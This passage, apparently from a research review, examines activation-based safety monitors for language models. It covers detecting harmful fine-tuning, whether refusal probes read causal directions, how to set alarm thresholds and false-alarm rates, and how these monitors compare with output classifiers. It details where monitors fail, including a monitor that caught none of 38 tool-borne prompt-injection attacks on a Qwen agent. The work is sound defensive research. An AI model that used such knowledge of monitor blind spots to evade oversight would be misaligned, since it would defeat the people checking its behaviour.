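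*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares the activations of a fine-tuned model with those of its base model on 10 to 30 prompts. In the main experiment, on a model with half a billion parameters, the method separated clean fine-tuning from fine-tuning with 1% harmful medical advice, with an AUROC of 1.000. But it would need changing to look for missing safety signals, because before computing its score it discards the features that fall most when the researcher exaggerates the difference between the models. Parekh treats these features as noise from writing style, but they could include a protective feature that fine-tuning had suppressed.

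### Does the model use the signal that the probe reads?

Several of these designs need to measure refusal, but a probe can detect refusal accurately without reading the signal that causes it. A June 2026 proposal is to check for this by removing the probe's direction from the activations and seeing whether the behavior changes. The supporting experiments compared directions found by subtracting averages with directions found by logistic regression.

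| Model and behavior | Removing the average-difference direction | Removing the logistic-regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Reduced it | Reduced it |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Raised it by 3 percentage points | Reduced it |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Reduced it | No clear effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Failed | Failed at three of four checkpoints |

The average difference between two groups of examples can give the wrong direction when the groups also differ in something irrelevant, such as formality or length. The proposed correction removes the main way examples vary within each group, then recomputes the direction. In Gemma-2, removing the corrected direction lowered refusal by 17 percentage points. Across 22 tests, the full procedure found a direction that affected behavior in 17 and raised an alarm in the other five. The cutoff for choosing between the original and corrected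 directions came from the same data, so the procedure may do worse on new models.

If removing the direction doesn't change the model's behavior, the model may still use it, because later layers may rebuild what the researcher removed. Researchers still need to compare any change they do find with the effect of removing random directions.

The harm reading, h, needs a different check. It should stay high when refusal is gone, but it doesn't have to cause refusal. A probe whose direction strongly affects refusal could be a good choice for p but a poor one for h.

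### From a score to an alarm policy

Even a reading that passes these checks needs a threshold and a rule for counting alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested how well monitors with high AUROCs perform as alarms. Monitors that combined activations with information from the text reached AUROCs of 0.957 on high-stakes requests and 0.935 on predicting refusals. With thresholds set for at most 5% false alarms, they caught 64% and 72% of the cases, respectively.

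The gap was much larger for an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B that received malicious instructions through its tools. One activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack. It also raised no false alarms, so its threshold was evidently too strict for the test data. Two other monitors had the opposite problem, with false alarm rates of 19% and 20% at thresholds set for 10%.

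Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If each check has a false-alarm rate p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 5% per check, a harmless task with ten checks has about a 40% chance of setting off an alarm. A developer should therefore set the threshold using the false-alarm rate for whole tasks or conversations.

Setting a threshold that reliably limits false alarms takes many harmless examples. Suppose the developer places the threshold at the highest score among m harmless conversations. The chance that the true false-alarm rate is still above 5% is at most 0.95ᵐ, so m must be at least 59 to keep that chance at or below 5%. For a 1% false-alarm rate, m must be at least 299. Many tokens from one conversation still count as one example. In another of Gao's tests, only 23 harmless examples were available, so the procedure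 set no threshold.

The harmless examples for a missing-signal alarm should include some that sound dangerous, since those are the most likely to set it off. The developer also needs to repeat the work after each model update, because an update can shift both readings.

### Would it be enough to monitor outputs?

A skeptic could argue that the internal alarms above are unnecessary, because a harmful reply has to appear as text or as an action, and a classifier can catch it there whatever happened inside the model. The classifier can also catch harmful answers to softly worded requests, which the internal alarms mostly miss.

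This argument is mostly right about stopping individual harmful replies, and an operator who could run only one monitor should probably choose a good output classifier. But output classifiers also miss things, as the Llama Guard result shows, and they can be slow. In Goren and colleagues' timings on a small Qwen model, 100 attack prompts took 18 seconds with AlignTree, 37 seconds when the model checked its own replies, and 915 seconds with a team of model-based reviewers. With an agent, a check after the action may be too late.

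Text can also look normal while a model is changing. In Parekh's experiment, the activation method detected a problem when 1% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, while a method that exaggerates the differences between two models' outputs detected nothing until 7.5% was harmful. The text test used only 30 prompts, so a larger one might have detected the problem at a lower percentage.

An operator also can't tell from an output classifier whether a harmful reply came from one clever prompt or from a safeguard that no longer works. If the model stops refusing harmful test requests, the operator can withdraw it, whereas blocking one reply leaves the fault in place for every other user.
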